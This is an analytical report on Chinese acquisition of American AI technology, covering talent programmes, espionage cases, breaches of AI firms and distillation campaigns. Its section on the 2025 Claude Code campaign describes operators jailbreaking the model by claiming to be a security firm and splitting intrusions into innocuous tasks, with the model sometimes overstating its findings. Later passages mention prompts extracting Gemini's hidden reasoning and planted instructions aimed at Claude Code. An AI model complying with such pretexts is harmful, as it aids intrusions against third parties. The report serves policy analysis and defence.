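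The best-documented example is an online contest for Atlanta in 2023. The host wrote on a Chinese website that it would "attract overseas talent" to China. The American finalists included projects on semiconductors and intelligent transistors. After the 2024 contest, the organisers boasted of collecting nearly 200 "overseas talent projects". In another 2024 series of contests, a Chinese city accepted only pitches that matched seven technologies in its industrial plans. The city pressed winners to set up a business there and hand over banking and passport details.

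The China Association for Science and Technology, a state-linked body that helps run many of these events, says its own annual contest has drawn more than 7,400 pitches since 2016. The 2024 contest drew 2,032, from 50 countries. Neither figure shows how many pitches came from American startups, or from American AI startups in particular.

The organisers' own words are good evidence that they want foreign inventors to move to China. Cities in many countries pay startups to relocate, and doing so is legal. The bulletin names no contestant whose technology was stolen, but it warns that, even without theft, a founder who reveals an invention in public before applying for a patent may lose the right to one. A founder who explains a training method to strangers without a confidentiality agreement may also lose trade-secret protection for it.

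### Talent programmes and their contracts

A recruit to a talent programme usually applies with the backing of a Chinese university, institute or company, proves their expertise and signs a contract that sets out pay, research funding and duties. A 2019 Senate investigation found that some contracts gave the Chinese side rights to recruits' inventions and required recruits to keep the terms secret. Signing such a contract can breach an employee's duties to an American employer even if the employee copies no files.

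The need to prove expertise can lead directly to theft, as it did with Yu Long, a researcher at United Technologies. According to ITIF, the Chinese side asked Long to support his application to the Thousand Talents Program with documents from his job, which included work on aircraft engines. Federal agents arrested him in November 2014 after he tried to fly to China with confidential documents on fighter-jet engines. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets, knowing it would benefit a foreign government or its agent. The case is at least "supported" on the four-degree scale, and would be "directed" if the people who asked for the documents knew that they belonged to his employer.

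Xiaorong You worked for Coca-Cola and then Eastman Chemical, and took secret formulas for coating food packaging by photographing a computer screen and laboratory equipment. Companies had spent about $120 million developing the coatings. A Chinese company agreed to pay her and to help her win Thousand Talents and provincial awards. After the theft, she and the company received millions of dollars in Chinese grants for a new business that would use the coatings. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021. This case is also rated "supported" because the grants went to the business built on the stolen formulas, whether or not the officials who paid them knew where the formulas came from.

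These two cases are the best-supported examples in this section because both rest on court records. But neither victim was a startup, and ITIF's account of the cases mentions no intelligence officer. The application guide for the programme that replaced Thousand Talents lists senior staff from "internationally renowned companies" as only one of its target groups, so it does not rule out people from startups.

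The evidence on startups comes from the Pentagon's 2021 study and concerns founders rather than employees. PYMNTS's *Tech Startups Seeking US Funding Could Be Vetted* reports that several founders with SBIR awards closed their American companies, joined Chinese talent programmes and went to work for institutions that support the PLA. The US government had paid for their research and lost the benefit of it. Whether any of them broke the law depends on what they had promised in return for the awards and whether the technology was subject to export controls.

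Lyons cites the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber as proof of a gap in the law. Lieber received $50,000 a month from a Chinese university while he ran an American laboratory. A jury convicted him of lying to the government and of tax offences, but prosecutors did not accuse him of stealing anything. Linwei Ding's case doesn't show a talent programme leading to theft either, because he applied to one months after he had copied most of the files he took from Google.

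### Paid interviews and consulting work

Expert networks are companies that arrange paid conversations between specialists and clients, often investors who want to understand an industry. An engineer at a startup might earn several hundred dollars for an hour on the phone. The client begins with general questions about the market and can gradually move to asking about unpublished plans or methods. Lyons says some networks pay thousands of dollars for proprietary information, but he names no network or case in his testimony.

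Fake consulting companies work in much the same way. In a video summarised by the law firm Steptoe, Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, said that foreign intelligence officers, or people working for them, use AI-generated personas and online consultancies to offer Americans paid work. They first ask for a harmless research paper, and later for secret government or company information. Rozhavsky spoke of foreign intelligence in general, and Steptoe's summary gives no Chinese example.

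Court records show that Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, admitted in 2020 that he had worked for Chinese intelligence. He set up a fake consultancy, advertised jobs online and received more than 400 CVs, mostly from American military and government staff with security clearances. He then paid some of the people he found to write reports. Chinese intelligence directed the operation. Its targets had access to government information, but the same method could be used on AI researchers. In November 2025, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned Parliament that Chinese agents were posing as headhunters to approach people in politics.

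### An institute that paid for British AI research

An academic cover is useful because scientists expect strangers to invite them to collaborate. The MSS officer Xu Yanjun used a university in Nanjing to reach the GE engineer David Zheng. On 30 September 2026 MI5 described a much larger operation, which targeted research that scientists had not yet done.

The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* reports that MI5 issued a public "Espionage Alert" about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). MI5 said the institute had "very strong ties" to the MSS, and that its main purpose was to fund academic work that improves the ministry's ability to spy. More than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to its projects, which covered subjects including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding one message inside another).

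MI5 believes that many of the academics acted in good faith and did not know who was behind the institute. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) explains that, under Britain's National Security Act 2023, it is an offence to materially help a foreign intelligence service if you ought reasonably to know you are doing so. After MI5's public alert, academics who work with CGTRI can hardly say they had no reason to know. It is still difficult to check whether CGTRI is involved, because it may supply the money while a Chinese university is the visible partner, and Britain has no national register of international research projects.

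The Chinese government called the alert "imaginary and purely fabricated" (Stan, 2026, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*). China's embassy in London accused British intelligence of undermining research cooperation (Hindustan Times, *UK spy agency MI5 accuses Chinese institution of espionage*). No court has tested MI5's claim, but it comes from a named agency and concerns a named institute, which makes it much more specific than most official warnings.

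If MI5 is right, the MSS wants AI research enough to pay for it through an intermediary. This supports part of Lyons's claim, although MI5's alert concerns British universities and does not describe any theft. The nearest equivalent for an American startup would be a customer who pays for custom research and hides who will use it.

### Family pressure and romance

The most serious allegation from Silicon Valley involves a threat to a relative. An FBI agent named Shenkin, who briefs startups and venture firms from San Francisco, told the technology news site Protocol that he had worked on a case in which Chinese government agents threatened an employee of a large technology company. They said his mother in China would lose her dialysis treatment unless he stole confidential information. If true, this would be "directed" theft, and it would support Lyons's point that Chinese nationals are often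 the first victims. The account rests on one official's word, and again the company was not a startup.

Romantic approaches get more publicity than the evidence justifies. Mulvenon said in 2025 that he was receiving large numbers of LinkedIn requests from attractive young Chinese women. Ordinary fraudsters send such requests too, so it is hard to tell from the requests alone who was behind them.

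The evidence that AI startups are targeted through romantic relationships is still anecdotal, though such relationships can lead to the loss of secrets. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii, pleaded guilty in 2014 to passing military secrets to a Chinese student with whom he was having a relationship. Prosecutors did not charge the student, and Bishop's conviction did not depend on proof that an intelligence service had sent her.

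### Have the MSS or the PLA tasked anyone against an AI startup?

No public case shows that Chinese intelligence officers have approached startups. They have recruited engineers at large companies and used fake consultancies, and according to MI5 they pay for AI research, so they are unlikely to have ruled out startups. But none of the known examples of investors, contests and talent programmes involving startups includes instructions or payments from an intelligence or military officer.

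Officials may have secret evidence, but their published guidance is more cautious than their speeches. NCSC writes about "foreign threat actors", which can mean a spy, a state-owned fund or a dishonest competitor. A founder may not need to know which of them is asking in order to decide whether to share data, but a government needs to know before deciding whether to accuse China of espionage.

### Why a small company may be easier to rob and slower to report it

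Sujai Shivakumar of CSIS told the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship that small companies often have no in-house lawyer, no cybersecurity team and nobody tracking threats. Hannas added that they struggle to find money and staff, cannot easily check who their partners are, and have few ways to seek redress. A startup may also have only one idea worth stealing, and to survive it must reveal to investors and customers why its technology is better.

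The most promising AI startups have plenty of American investors to choose from, so they have little need to take money from a stranger. The danger is greater for a startup that has failed to raise its next round but still owns a useful method or chip design.

Lyons says a startup that accepts venture money has "no way to know" whether the money comes with orders from Chinese intelligence. But NCSC tells startups that they "are not helpless" and advises them to identify their most valuable secrets before looking for money, find out who owns the investor, and decide in advance what they will refuse to show. These steps cost little and would defeat a crude approach, but they would work less well against a state investor hidden behind several funds.

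The cost of investigating and suing, one of Lyons's reasons for silence, applies to private startups. Two others, the fear of a falling share price and the accounting rules for public companies, hardly do. A founder may also worry that news of a theft will scare off the next investor or buyer, and one who depends on federal grants has a reason not to draw attention to a Chinese shareholder. Startups therefore probably underreport thefts, but nobody has measured whether they report less than large companies do.

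### What Chinese money and researchers have contributed

Concern about Chinese investors in American startups is about a decade old. *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (2018), a study by DIUx, the Pentagon's innovation unit, found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 per cent of all American venture deals between 2015 and 2017 and favoured the same technologies as American investors. That preference could reflect Beijing's plans or the wish to make money.

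MacroPolo (2018) accepted that some new controls were probably necessary but argued that the Pentagon's study had misread the investments. The study cited a steep rise in the total value of funding rounds that Chinese investors had joined, but these totals include the other investors' money and so overstate how much came from China. MacroPolo mainly argued that startups could find money elsewhere but could not easily replace their links to partners and suppliers in cities such as Shenzhen. Sender (2024), in *Investors, entrepreneurs, and good ideas are becoming collateral damage*, makes a similar complaint about the wider contest over technology with military uses.

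Startups have a stronger reason to hire Chinese researchers than to accept Chinese capital. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that heard Shedd, said that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States are of Chinese origin, and that Silicon Valley would not exist without them. Lyons agrees that attracting Chinese talent is one of America's decisive advantages. The 38 per cent figure doesn't measure how many of these researchers founded or joined startups, but an AI company that refused to hire people of Chinese origin would lose a large share of the best candidates in order to guard against a small number of thieves.

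It is unclear whether Chinese investment has done more good than harm. Chinese investors joined a large share of American venture deals over three years, while the public examples of theft by an investor are few and mostly anonymous. Some victims may have stayed silent or never noticed, but most of these deals probably involved no theft. A few thefts could still do serious harm if they involved the most valuable technology.

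Stricter screening could also drive away the young AI companies the Pentagon most wants to work with. Defense One (2025) reported on new Pentagon rules that require any company with even a small classified contract to disclose possible foreign influence or investment. An established defence contractor can do this easily, but a startup that also sells to consumers may have Chinese investors and employ Chinese researchers.

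## Break-ins at AI companies and their suppliers

Screening investors and employees does not stop hackers from breaking in over the internet, and they have attacked AI companies and their suppliers several times since 2023. The best-known cases include only one in which a company publicly accused a group sponsored by the Chinese state. In that case, the hackers used the AI company's model to attack other organisations.

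### OpenAI's internal messages, 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technology and stole details of the technology's design. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public, because no customer or partner had lost data. The New York Times reported the break-in in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. The Star also ran the article, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

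The executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not tell the FBI. A company investigating alone can study its own logs, but it can't question suspects or read a foreign agency's messages. The case rates as "no link shown", but as far as the public knows, nobody outside the company has investigated whether there was a link.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. He said the firing was political, and the company said his security concerns had not led to it. His memo is relevant to how well OpenAI protected itself, but it is not evidence of who the hacker was.

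### The phishing emails of May 2024

A year later, hackers emailed an infected attachment to fewer than ten people, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation. The email-security company Proofpoint described the campaign without naming the organisation. That October, OpenAI disclosed in *SweetSpecter* (2024) that its employees had been among the targets. Its account included an email supplied by Proofpoint, so the two companies were almost certainly describing the same campaign.

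The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Opening the attachment would have given the hackers control of the computer. OpenAI's filters stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. The hackers also wrote to some employees' personal accounts. OpenAI describes the attempts as failures but does not explain what happened with the personal accounts.

Proofpoint thought the hackers were probably looking for unpublished information about generative AI, but it was less sure who they were. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, had earlier suggested that the malware's operators spoke Chinese. Proofpoint found the same traces of language in earlier campaigns but had no further evidence to add. Cisco Talos later took the emails as a sign that the malware was being used more widely, which makes it weaker evidence of any one user's identity.

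Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on American plans to limit China's access to generative AI. But Proofpoint first recorded most of the campaign's files that day, so the hackers had probably prepared the campaign before Reuters published its report.

OpenAI called the group "suspected China-based", relying on an outside source's assessment. If that source was Proofpoint, the two accounts count as one attribution. As in the Nortel case, a base in China would not show who the hackers worked for, so this case is also rated "no link shown".

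### The campaign that used Claude, 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the hackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

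The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At one technology company, the operators had Claude search databases for proprietary information and sort it by its value to an intelligence service. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

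Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, but it did not publish the evidence. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that Anthropic left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. A security consultant quoted by The Stack complained that Anthropic hadn't given even an "attribution hint".

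Anthropic could read the hackers' instructions to its model, which gave it a better view than most investigators get. It may also have had good reasons to keep its methods secret. But outsiders have to take its word. Anthropic discussed the campaign again the following September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), using the weaker phrase "suspected state-sponsored" without explaining the change.

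If the original judgement is right, the state at least supported the campaign. Even then, we would learn little from the campaign about AI startups, because Anthropic did not name the victims or say that any of them developed AI.

### Mercor and the poisoned library, 2026

Mercor, by contrast, is a startup that holds secrets the largest AI companies want to protect. It recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Mercor confirmed at the end of March 2026 that hackers had breached its systems.

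The intruders reached Mercor through LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a criminal group known as TeamPCP inserted malicious code into LiteLLM in March. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) puts the number of affected companies in the thousands. Mercor was the first to confirm publicly that it was affected, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), a volunteer-run service that tracks attacks. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code.

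The customers' losses are less clear. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the attack may have exposed the methods that leading companies use to train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. Lawyers filed a class action over the exposure of more than 40,000 people's data.

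Nobody has publicly tied the theft to China. Google describes TeamPCP as financially motivated, and Lapsus$ also wanted money. But extortionists may sell what they steal. A Chinese competitor or one of i-Soon's government clients could have bought Mercor's files, though there is no public evidence that either did.

Criminals have since attacked AI companies more systematically. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking group that broke into an AI supplier's testing system, then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The group tried and failed to get access to an unreleased Claude model. Of these campaigns, this one attacked the most AI companies. The group was not Chinese and, according to Anthropic, was not working for a state.

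### How researchers decide who was behind an intrusion

Investigators first group intrusions that share servers, malware or working habits, and label each group. To work out who is behind a group, they look at the language of the code, the hours when the hackers are active and the organisations they attack. Linking the hackers to a government requires further evidence, such as an intercepted order, a payment record or a leak like i-Soon's. Security companies seldom have such evidence, and the intelligence agencies that do usually keep it secret.

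Attributing an intrusion to a group and linking that group to a government are separate judgements, and each adds uncertainty that a headline can easily hide. Google has tracked a group it calls UNC6508 through the networks of North American research institutions. Malpedia's *UNC6508*, an entry in a public malware catalogue, records that Google attributed the intrusions to this group with high confidence, because of overlapping infrastructure and the choice of targets. That confidence does not cover whether the group takes orders from Beijing. The entry calls the group "PRC-nexus", a looser term that means a connection to China, while CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that's been lurking in networks undetected* calls it state-sponsored.

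If analysts blame China for a break-in partly because the victim makes something Beijing wants, citing that break-in as proof that China steals what it wants is circular. Hackers can also mislead analysts by using one another's tools or planting false clues.

The sophistication of an attack used to help identify who was behind it, because only a well-funded team could attack many organisations at once. Anthropic now considers it an unreliable guide, since AI models can do much of the work of such a team. One Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic caught was targeting about fifty organisations, including foreign government agencies, and ran a system that collected public military documents around the clock. Two of its members were undergraduates in Hunan province, one of whom was being interviewed for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group scanned networks abroad, but all its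 hands-on intrusions were against victims in China.

Anthropic called this an espionage operation but did not name a sponsor. An investigator who had seen only the scans of foreign ministries might well have blamed the MSS.

### CrowdStrike's 58 per cent

On 9 June 2026 the security company CrowdStrike (2026) published its annual study of attacks on technology companies under the headline "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". According to the study, China-linked groups accounted for more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the sector between April 2025 and March 2026.

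The sector covers hardware, software, semiconductors and IT consulting, so the figure isn't a count of attacks on AI companies. It also leaves out the busiest state-backed group, North Korea's Famous Chollima, whose members get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. According to TechInformed, CrowdStrike excluded the group because its volume of intrusions would have skewed the data. Famous Chollima carried out 47 per cent of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions, in which a person operates inside the network.

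The right-hand column below shows the results with the group included again. It assumes CrowdStrike's two percentages describe the same kind of intrusion, which may not be exactly true.

| Country | Share as published | Share with Famous Chollima included |
|---|---|---|
| China | 58.5% | About 31% |
| North Korea | 22% | About 59% |
| Iran | 14.6% | About 8% |
| Russia | 4.9% | About 3% |

Which country comes first depends on whether the group is counted. Someone worried about the theft of designs has good reason to leave it out, because CrowdStrike found that its members mainly want to earn money for the regime.

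CrowdStrike's summary gives only percentages, not the total number of intrusions. The smallest total that fits all four published shares is 41, split into 24, 9, 6 and 2. The true total may be much larger, but if it is close to 41, reclassifying a few cases would change China's share by several percentage points.

Criminals carried out 65 per cent of all hands-on intrusions against technology companies, so the 58 per cent is a share of a minority of those intrusions.

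The headline about stolen AI goes further than the findings. CrowdStrike (2026) wrote in its summary that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for China, but none of its examples is a documented theft of AI technology. One group went after email systems in East and Southeast Asia, another tried common passwords on more than 340 mostly American organisations, and a third kept long-term access to North American technology companies. CrowdStrike adds that Chinese hackers also break into technology companies to reach their customers, as with the chat-software supplier Comm100. That motive could explain many of these attacks.

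China's embassy in Washington replied that China opposes hacking and fights it under the law, and it rejected what it called "vilification and smears".

### What a security company can see

A security company mostly sees its own customers' networks and the incidents that victims pay it to investigate. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) has a wider view because it draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, as well as misuse of Google's Gemini models and its own research. An AI developer such as Anthropic sees little beyond what people do with its model.

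A vendor's figures can understate Chinese espionage even when its headlines exaggerate it, because all of these counts probably underrepresent startups that cannot afford such services, as well as the most careful hackers. UNC6508 entered a medical research university in September 2023 and stayed until November 2025, and Google believes the victims it knows of are only a fraction of the total.

These companies also sell protection against the attackers they describe. CrowdStrike's summary ends with an offer of a free trial, and Anthropic followed its account of the Claude campaign with advice to use AI for defence. This commercial interest is more likely to influence which findings make the headline than to make the findings false, since a vendor that kept getting things wrong would lose credibility with expert customers.

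### Google's September 2026 report

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* summarises Google's 8 September report on the second quarter of 2026. Google found that UNC6508, a China-linked hacking group, was specifically seeking proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. This is the best public evidence that such a group wants American AI research, although the known victims are not startups.

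The same hackers may be using AI as well as stealing it. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects them of installing freely available models on networks they had broken into. This would have given them free computing power and hidden their activity from the companies that sell access to AI models.

In the cases where Google described stolen models, the thieves were extortionists. One gang took drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that another gang stole source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that uses AI to generate media. These cases suggest that a small AI company has at least as much reason to fear a ransom demand as a foreign intelligence service.

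### Has a Chinese service stolen a frontier model?

There appears to be no public record of a Chinese intelligence service stealing a frontier model's weights. In February 2026, Google said in *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled and patient hackers who usually work for a state. The models in Google's September cases belonged to smaller developers or to companies that use AI in other industries.

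Hackers can sometimes use a closed model without having its weights. The security firm Halborn (2026) wrote that unauthorised users had used Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back because it was good at finding software flaws. Anthropic can cut off such users, as it can people who misuse paid accounts, but it could not recall stolen weights.

The lack of a public case is only moderately reassuring. An intelligence service that had stolen weights would keep quiet, and a victim that knew might too, as OpenAI did after a break-in in 2023. A break-in can also go unnoticed for years, as when UNC6508 spent two years inside a university network. But leading companies have had years to watch for anyone copying a file that large.

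The most detailed public study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws, and sorted attackers into five levels of capability. At the fourth level, a capable state agency runs a routine operation with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. At the fifth, one of the most capable states makes the theft a top priority and commits about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

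RAND matched these with five levels of security. It concluded that no company could reach the highest level at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. For companies that own frontier models, this supports Lyons's claim that they cannot defend themselves alone, provided that China makes stealing the model weights a top priority. Companies can do a lot by themselves against less determined attackers. RAND's advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and preparing for dishonest insiders.

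RAND measured attackers partly by headcount, which had become less reliable by late 2026. Anthropic's September report describes a lone activist who used AI to target 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. More people can now carry out attacks that once took a team, so a company needs better security to keep out as many attackers as before.

The methods have changed much less. Anthropic found that hackers still relied on stolen passwords, missing software updates and deceptive emails, and that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Poisoned software is harder to keep out because the malicious code arrives inside a product the company trusts. A frontier company with excellent defences can still lose its training methods if it has shared them with a supplier, like Mercor, that installs poisoned software.

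## Copying models through their outputs: the distillation campaigns

A competitor can learn a great deal from an AI model by asking it questions and keeping the answers, without breaking into its maker's network. This technique is called distillation, and Chinese companies' use of it became one of Washington's main complaints about Chinese AI in 2026. It is also one of the hardest of those complaints to describe as espionage, because the companies were using a product that American firms sell to the public.

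### How a teacher's answers become training data

Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. With today's language models, a developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers and trains the student to write similar ones.

For example, the question might be when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours and 35 minutes. The teacher model writes that two hours after 9:40 is 11:40, and another 35 minutes makes it 12:15. The developer stores the question and the whole answer as one training example.

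During training, the student receives the question and the opening of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. If the teacher's next word is "12:15" and the student gives it a probability of only 0.2, the training program records an error of 1.61, the negative natural logarithm of 0.2. It then adjusts the student's weights slightly to make "12:15" more likely. When the probability reaches 0.6, the error falls to 0.51. The program does this for every word of every answer. After thousands of examples, the student also works step by step through timetables that were not in its training data.

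Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a real example in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026. They then used them to train a model made by the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

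*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that developers collect a teacher model's written reasoning as well as its answers, which teaches the student model how to reach an answer. They may also use the teacher to remove errors and duplicates from training data they already own. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at hard problems, so that the student learns which strategies work. Some grading tasks, such as judging whether a large program still works after someone has rewritten it in another programming language, require a very capable model.

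### Why the student is not a copy

The developer sees only the teacher's answers to the questions it was asked, never its weights. Training the student also requires a good base model, engineers and chips. Distillation therefore cannot "steal" a model wholesale, as Toner told the Senate.

American companies routinely distil their own models. Google distils its large Gemini models into the faster, cheaper Flash versions, and OpenAI sells business customers tools for distillation. Academics also distil commercial models for research, which companies generally accept as long as nobody is building a commercial rival. The limits are mostly contractual. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

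### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap reasoning model R1 had alarmed American investors a year earlier. OpenAI complained of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters. It said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees get round its access restrictions by using third-party services that hid where the requests came from. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1 came out.

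Google published its own findings the same day. In one campaign, someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) suggests that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems detected the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning.

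Toner testified that all three American companies had described attacks by Chinese firms. Mahmood, a witness at a House hearing the same month, also listed Google among the companies accusing Chinese rivals. But Google attributed the attempts to private companies and researchers around the world and, as CNAS notes, did not identify particular actors.

The most detailed disclosure came on 23 February, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

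| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | What tied the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Data about the requests, which led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Data about the requests, which matched senior staff's public profiles |
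| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Data about the requests, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax made about four-fifths of the requests, while DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, made about one per cent. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

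Anthropic was highly confident in these attributions and gave more reasons for them than it had when it blamed the Chinese state for the 2025 hacking campaign. Its claim was also narrower, since it named companies but did not accuse the government of running them. Outsiders still cannot examine the account records.

The value of the 16 million exchanges depends partly on their length. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, estimated that they contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models process. CNAS says even a third of that total would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the set of worked answers DeepSeek used in training R1, which contained an estimated 6.4 billion tokens.

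That overstates the difference, because a third of the total is 8 to 21 times as large. The three companies also took unequal shares. By Lambert's method, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 set. Anthropic therefore detected a large amount of copying by MiniMax and Moonshot but a modest amount by DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have collected more without Anthropic noticing, or from other companies' models.

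### The White House memorandum of 23 April

The day after Lyons and Toner testified to the Senate, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum to federal agencies that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American frontier models, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The memorandum named no companies. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) quotes his admission that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". They could still appear comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost.

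Kratsios had written where the entities were based without saying who backed them, but news outlets made a stronger accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called the actors "China-backed", and ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* attributed the campaign to China itself.

He promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate their defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The State Department also told its embassies to raise the subject and sent a formal protest to Beijing. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) judged these steps reasonable but too weak to stop the Chinese laboratories.

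### The advisory of 8 September

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went much further in a joint advisory on 8 September, accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The table combines the accounts in Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

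| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024 to help train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT from mid-2025 for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracted reasoning and training data, and tried to manipulate Claude Code with planted instructions |
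| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations". A reseller holds many accounts with American AI companies and sells access to people who cannot buy it themselves, so the American company sees the reseller's account, not the real customer. Most of these customers may be ordinary programmers and translators. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation requests mixed among unrelated ones.

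CNAS notes that the three companies Anthropic caught used similar methods, and takes this as a sign of "possibly coordinated" efforts. The resellers may also explain the similarity, because companies that buy from the same resellers, or from resellers using the same free software, would look similar without any coordination.

The agencies also objected that the $5.6 million DeepSeek was widely reported to have spent on training leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. That figure had persuaded many people that a frontier model could be cheap. The objection is correct, but DeepSeek's technical report had presented the figure as the cost of V3's final training run alone, excluding earlier research and experiments.

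Paying for the answers would not have added much to DeepSeek's total either. American companies then charged roughly $15 to $60 per million tokens for their leading models' output. At those prices, a set of 6.4 billion tokens would have cost about $100,000 to $400,000. American companies had paid for the expensive part, which was developing the teacher model.

### What did the Chinese government know?

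According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes distillation as something leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage but do not direct.

American intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the advisory uses the word this way, it leaves a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the government did not know about the campaigns. Even if the government did know, that would not show that it ordered them. On the four-degree scale, the campaigns rate as "tolerated" if the agencies are right, but none of the evidence reported from the advisory shows what any official knew.

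Official Chinese policy gives some weight to the idea that the state encourages distillation. In January 2026, eight government agencies published plans for AI in manufacturing that included support for the technique, though Reuters found that Chinese government documents do not instruct companies to distil American models. A general policy in favour of a standard technique is too remote from any one campaign for that campaign to count as "supported" by the state.

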